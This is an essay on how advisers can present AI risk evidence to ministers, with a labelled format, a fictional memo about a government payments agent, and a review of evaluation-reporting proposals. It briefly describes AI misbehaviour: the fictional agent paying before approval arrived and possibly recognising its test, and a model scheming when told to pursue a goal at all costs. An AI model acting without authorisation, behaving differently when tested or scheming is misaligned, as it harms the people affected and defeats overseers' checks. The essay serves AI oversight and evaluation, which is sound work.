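These documents differ a good deal in how useful they are to a government. OpenAI's study of simulated deployment is narrower than Anthropic's risk reports. Its predictions come with a record of past errors, so officials have some idea how far to trust them, but officials must still estimate how much harm a given rate of misbehaviour would do. Anthropic's reports start with test results and end with a judgment on whether the company's work benefits society. They cover what governments most want to know, but readers can check much less of what they contain.

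The International AI Safety Report 2026 is closer to what a minister would expect from an independent adviser. Bengio and colleagues survey evidence from many developers and do not recommend particular policies. They describe how companies released models after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons, and they separate what the tests left open from what the companies decided. Anthropic, by contrast, put its ratings and its cost-benefit verdict under one heading.

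A minister cannot use a survey of this kind to decide whether to approve a model that comes out next month, and the survey can be only as candid as its sources. Suppose the next edition had to describe how much AI was speeding up research in the summer of 2026, and its contributors had only the public version of Anthropic's August report. They would properly quote the company's statement, "not yet by a factor of 2". Dozens of governments would then read an accurate, carefully sourced sentence that suggested a speedup further from the threshold than Anthropic's private estimate.

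## A format for advice that marks each kind of claim

Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would have been much harder to misread if the company had called it an estimate and given a range. Advisers to ministers could label their own claims this way without waiting for developers to do so. In the format below, authors label every main claim as a measurement, an estimate or a value choice, and supply the details that label requires. Nearly every element comes from an existing standard or proposal, but the combination is new and untested.

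### Building the memo step by step

The author begins with what the decision-maker has to decide, and by when, a step modelled on the National Research Council's later reports.

Next, the author splits any sentence that makes more than one kind of claim and labels each part. The format includes a label for value choices, which Directive 203 lacks. Only claims that could affect the decision need labels, because a memo with a label on every clause would be hard to read.

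For a measurement, the author states which version of the system the testers used, what they did, how many times they did it, and the margin of error. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for these details in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do with chemistry and biology. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks for much the same.

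The conditions of a test can change what its result means. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology troubleshooting test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both its o3 model and the older o1. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. When the test's makers required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An official who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that the new model was no better.

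An estimate needs more:

- a numerical range, with the assumption behind each end of it
- the author's confidence in the evidence, in a separate sentence
- the linchpin assumption
- any dissent among the assessors
- the evidence that would change the estimate

The number goes in the sentence because Budescu and colleagues found that a table of definitions did little to help readers. The separate sentence on confidence and the linchpin come from Directive 203. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) also calls for developers to publish their assumptions. The last two items come from STREAM, which asks developers to describe notable disagreements and to say what evidence could have overturned their conclusions.

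For a value choice, the author sets out the options and their consequences without advocating any of them, a practice taken from Directive 203. Following the example of Canvey Island, the author also names the office that must decide.

### The minister's memo, rewritten

This version uses the figures from the payments example and adds dates, a version number and a dissenting assessor. All of these details are fictional.

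> *Decision.* The minister must decide by 31 March whether the payments agent, version 2.1, should start work, and with what safeguards. Until then, staff will keep processing claims by hand.
>
> *Short answer.* We put the chance of a serious incident in the first year at about 0.8%, but this depends on an assumed error rate that nobody has measured. A one-month trial would show whether the assumption is badly wrong.
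>
> 1\. *Measurement.* In January, version 2.1 processed 300 different dummy claims and took no unauthorised action. For claims like these, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unauthorised actions is 1%, or 100 a month. No claim involved a supplier with new bank details, and the agent may have recognised the test. In ten runs it paid just before the approval arrived. If those payments count as unauthorised, the upper bound is 5.6%.
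>
> 2\. *Estimate.* The chance that the agent causes a serious incident in its first year, leaving pensioners and suppliers unpaid for weeks, is about 0.8%. It is 0.1% if the agent takes an unauthorised action once in 100,000 payments, as we assume, and 70% if it does so once in 100. Our confidence is low because no test supports the assumed rate. One of our three assessors considers the higher rate five times as likely as the others do, which would make the overall chance 3.6%. We would abandon our assumption if staff caught two or more unauthorised actions during a month of approving every payment by hand. We put the chance of that at 1.4%.
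>
> 3\. *No estimate.* Nobody has tested the next version. Approving only version 2.1 would let the minister avoid relying on a guess.
>
> 4\. *Value choice, for the minister.* The options are below. An incident would mostly hurt people who have no say in this decision. Full deployment costs less on average than waiting a year only if the minister counts a serious incident as a loss of less than about £270 million.

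| Option | Consequences |
|---|---|
| Deploy in full now | Saves about £2 million in the first year; 0.8% chance of a serious incident |
| Deploy, with a person approving every payment above £500 | Prevents most large losses; delays a tenth of claims by two days |
| Have staff approve every payment for a month, then decide again | Costs about £170,000 in overtime; tests the assumed error rate |
| Keep processing claims by hand for a year | Costs about £2 million; 0.07% chance that staff cause a serious incident |

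The memo is several times longer than the original, but a minister can still read it in ten minutes. It replaces the original's second sentence, "The agent does not take unauthorised actions", with an upper bound for a stated kind of claim. It also replaces "low" with a number and omits "acceptable".

A threshold of two catches a month separates a good agent from a bad one fairly well. If staff catch nine in ten unauthorised actions, an agent that takes one per 100,000 payments would reach two catches in only about one month in 260, and an agent that takes one per 1,000 payments would stay below two in only about one month in 800.

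A month without catches would be reassuring, but it would not confirm the assumption. An agent that takes an unauthorised action once in 10,000 payments would have a clean month about 41% of the time, and its chance of causing a serious incident would still be about 1.2% a year. The minister would therefore have good reason to keep some checks after a clean month.

### Busy readers and unread caveats

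Officials may say they wanted an answer and got a table. For *Evaluation Cards*, a project that organises published test results, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who produce or use AI evaluations. All the policy interviewees said policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical results.

The short answer at the top of the memo is for these readers. The adviser can't make it a plain yes or no without guessing how much the minister minds unpaid pensions, but can make it conditional by using the £270 million figure. A minister who is sure that an incident would be worse than that can rule out immediate full deployment without studying the error rates.

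Caveats are a harder problem. Robert Kennedy did not remember the many caveats in the 1962 estimate on Cuba. The memo puts its main caveat in the short answer. The memo's estimate gives that caveat as two numbers, 0.1% and 70%, which are harder to skim past than a warning that "considerable uncertainty remains". Less important caveats can go in an annex.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends diagrams for executives, supported by words and numbers. It also recommends stating the chance of harm rather than the chance of safety. In medicine, patients are more willing to accept a drug when told that 90% of people have no side effects than when told that 10% do. Similarly, "a 99.2% chance of no serious incident" would be accurate but would probably make the minister too comfortable.

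### Blame, neglect and recommendations

Experts could use the label "value choice" to avoid awkward questions. An assessor who is afraid of being wrong might write that the minister must decide whether the agent is reliable enough, and leave out the 0.8%. The format makes this difficult because it requires the assessor to give the consequences of each option, which can't be done without estimates. A reviewer can also apply the agreement test. If knowing the agent's error rate would settle the matter, the assessor should still give the minister an estimate.

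It would also help if a named evaluator signed the estimates. Barrett and colleagues describe a "sentencing statement", in which an evaluator writes in the first person that the reasoning is sound, that they have looked for doubts and that they have identified evidence that could prove them wrong. An evaluator who has signed such a statement cannot later blame the minister for a bad estimate.

Officials could also misuse the "value choice" label by treating it as permission to ignore the experts altogether, but it applies only to the fourth item of the memo. A minister who deploys in full must either accept a 0.8% chance of a serious incident or explain why the figure is wrong. The format can't prevent a bad decision, but if the department records the minister's choice and reasons beside the memo, Parliament or an auditor can later see whether the minister accepted the risk or disputed the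 figure.

Some assessors will want to say what they would do. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that evaluations should lead to concrete recommendations, from not releasing a model to releasing it without limits. Leicht does not insist that evaluators make these recommendations themselves, and accepts that doing so would take them beyond their observations into questions of value.

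The format allows assessors to recommend an option after setting out the choices, provided they state the value premise behind the recommendation. A minister will probably ask "What would you do?" anyway, and an informal spoken answer leaves no record. An assessor might write, "We would choose the one-month trial, because we count a serious incident as a loss of well over £270 million." A minister who disagrees with that valuation can then reject the recommendation and still trust the estimate.

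Policymakers may wrongly give an expert's preference the authority of the test results, so outside evaluators, especially those who hope to work for the vendor again, should usually leave the recommendation to the department's own adviser.

### What existing proposals cover

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for publishing the evidence behind assessments so that readers need not rely on the assessor's judgment. The table compares this proposal with four others.

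| Proposal | Measurements | Estimates | Value choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Detailed rules for chemical and biological benchmarks | Conclusions, dissent and what would overturn them | Asks how results affected the developer's decisions |
| Evaluation Cards | Flags missing details in published results | Not covered | Not covered |
| Declare and Justify | Assumptions behind the tests | Assumptions behind forecasts of future models | Halts development if assumptions are not justified |
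| Safety cases with stated confidence | Used as evidence | A probability for each part of the argument | Contained in the word "unacceptable" |
| Cotra's evidence transparency | Published as fully as possible | Readers can form their own | Brings in outsiders with different incentives |

STREAM is the most useful of these for someone writing the measurement part of a memo. It has 28 criteria, and McCaslin and colleagues supply a template and sample text. They state that it rates the reporting, not the quality of the tests or of the conclusions about risk. A developer could therefore score well by reporting a weak test thoroughly.

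Reed and colleagues applied 23 of the criteria to reports on three leading models from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. At least one report fully met eight of the criteria, but no report even partly met seven others. None of the three stated concrete conditions that would have overturned the developer's conclusions. These companies were among the most open in the industry, so developers will probably find the format's item on what would change an estimate the least familiar.

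Evaluation Cards are far broader but much less detailed. Software collects published scores and flags missing information. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of about 50,000 results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported comparable results, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold.

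An official could use an evaluation card to check a memo's measurements before relying on them. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* warns that the cards do not certify any model as safe, and that a blank means "not reported" rather than a low score. The cards do not cover what a score implies for a payments system.

*Declare and Justify* covers that step from scores to conclusions. For existing models, Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions: that the testers have thought of every way the system could do harm, that a system that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one, and that the testers have drawn out the system's full ability. They add seven more for forecasts about future models. They think developers may be able to justify the first three for misuse by criminals, but currently see no clear way to justify them for harm an AI system causes by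 acting on its own.

A standard list is a good prompt for reviewers, but it can omit the assumption a conclusion depends on. The payments memo depends on an error rate of 1 in 100,000, which is on neither list. Barnett and Thiergart would also halt development when experts judge the justifications inadequate, at least for high-risk systems. This places the burden of proof on developers, but the proposal doesn't specify how sure the experts must be beyond "very high probability". The format would treat the exact probability required as a value choice for a named office.

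A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett and colleagues tried to put a number on confidence in a small part of one, about detecting new kinds of AI-enabled cyberattack and taking the system offline within a week. The argument had seven components, and the conclusion required all of them to be right. If they are independent and equally likely to be right, then 95% confidence in the conclusion requires

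$$p^7 = 0.95, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.993.$$

Each component must be 99.3% certain. With illustrative values between 60% and 90% for the components, confidence in the conclusion fell to about 17%. A more cautious method, which adds the doubts instead of multiplying the probabilities, put that confidence at zero.

Multiplying confidences also makes a developer who forgets a doubtful component look more confident than one who includes it, because each doubtful component lowers the total. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough cases may score worse. The format therefore requires an overall estimate and its linchpin, but not a calculated confidence for every step.

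They also recognize that "unacceptable risk" needs a definition, and suggest one of the form "more than an X% chance of losing over $Y billion". Choosing X and Y is a value judgment. If the developer makes it, it becomes part of the safety case, and an official who accepts the case's conclusion also accepts the developer's limit.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that completing any of these forms does not guarantee that the evidence supports the claim. It proposes that providers supply evidence about what a system can do and where it fails, and that deployers justify using it in a particular setting. For the payments agent, the vendor could supply the test logs, but the department would have to write the estimate, because only the department knows how many errors its checks miss.

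### Publishing the evidence, and keeping some of it secret

Cotra doubts that tidy claims are the field's greatest need. Cotra finds companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify cleanly, and wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence about this risk. Other scientists would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence means.

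Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn useful details about how their competitors manage risks, a subject they find legally and socially difficult to discuss in private. Scientists outside the companies, who bear the risks of a catastrophe but gain much less from speed, could join the debate about standards. And everyone could see which evaluators do careful work, so companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

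A minister won't read the published evidence, so they still need a short memo. Publishing the evidence makes that memo more trustworthy, because an assessor could otherwise print a neat range without any support. Each estimate should therefore cite evidence that other experts can examine. Cotra's doubts also apply to the format itself, because where the science is immature, an honest range for a catastrophic risk may run from one in a million to one in ten. An adviser should report that range, even though it looks unhelpful, instead of narrowing it to look competent.

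Secrecy limits how much advisers can disclose. Cotra accepts that limited capacity and confidentiality rule out perfect transparency. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included an appendix on methods but left out METR's prompts and code. Some details of biological tests could help an attacker, and other details could help a competitor, such as those redacted from METR's study of Anthropic.

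McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Anyone writing a memo that relies on such a statement should say which details are missing, who has seen them and whether they could change the estimate. For the minister, the statement is still testimony, even if the body that saw the details regards them as a measurement.

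Testimony is only as reliable as the witness. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluation. METR's staff contributed to both AEF-1 and STREAM, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), so one of the organisations that such rules govern also helped to write them. These are good reasons to print the witness's ties to the developer beside the statement, though they don't show that any evaluator has slanted a result.

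### When testing takes the place of a decision

A department can also commission careful assessments repeatedly and never act on them. Leicht, writing around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, warned that developers were releasing models alongside worrying test results that had no effect on the release, and that everyone was getting used to this. If a model then did no visible damage, opponents of regulation could cite that as proof that evaluators' warnings deserve little weight.

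Leicht also describes how people draw opposite conclusions from the same result. When a model schemes after testers instructed it to pursue a goal at all costs, worried readers see a dangerous ability, while sceptics see a model following instructions. Stating the test conditions beside the result would help a little. The two groups would still disagree about how often real users give such instructions, but that is an estimate researchers can study.

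Test results have since led to more action than Leicht feared they would. For example, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 partly because of its test results. But his worry still applies to a department that finds it easier to order another study than to make a decision. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

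The format reduces the temptation to delay in two ways. The decision line includes a deadline and what happens until then, so readers can see that inaction is a choice with its own consequences. The author also pairs the evidence that would change the estimate with an action. For example, the minister could order staff before the trial month begins to switch the agent off on the second catch, because without that order somebody will suggest waiting for a third.

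### How to test the format

The labels are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. Researchers could ask officials to label a hundred claims from real assessments, working separately, and then calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of claims on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.75.

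Two reviewers for Evaluation Cards reached high agreement on a similar task, sorting 730 recommendations from research papers into categories with kappas of about 0.87 to 0.90. But they were researchers with a detailed coding scheme. In Marcoci and colleagues' study, practice did not clearly help students agree on a similar distinction. The hundred claims should include plenty of mixed sentences such as "the risk is low", because simple factual claims, such as a count of test runs, are easy to label.

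Where labels differ, a department could use the method Reed and colleagues used. Usually, two of the three assessed each test independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They thought some subjective judgment was unavoidable even with a detailed rubric.

Testing comprehension needs a randomised trial, which Barrett and colleagues recommend for safety communications generally. They add that the people who designed the communication should not take part in evaluating it. Researchers would randomly assign officials to read either the original five-sentence memo or the rewritten one, then ask them what the testers had observed, how likely a serious incident was, what the estimate depended on and who had to decide.

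Readers would probably do better with the rewritten memo, but perhaps only because it contains more information. A fair trial therefore needs a third group, who read the same facts without the labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 90 people in each group. They should also vary the memo's estimate of the probability of an incident and see whether officials' decisions change with it. If officials choose the same option at 0.1% and at 10%, they are not using the estimate, even if they remember it correctly.

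Scoring the estimates takes longest. *Declare and Justify* noted in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of forecasting what AI models would be able to do. Departments could build one for their own advice by keeping every checkable forecast, such as the 1.4% chance of two or more catches, and scoring it when the result comes in. They could also score ranges if authors state how confident they are that each range contains the true value. Out of 50 independent ranges given with 80% confidence, about 40 should contain the true value. A well-calibrated author would get 34 or fewer only about 3% of the time, so bad luck would be an unlikely explanation for such a result.

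The 0.8% estimate itself will remain almost untestable. If the estimate is correct, even a hundred departments running such agents for a year would expect fewer than one serious incident in total, and there would be about a 45% chance of none. Departments should therefore pool their records, and score the error rates and missed payments that go into the estimate as well as the incidents.
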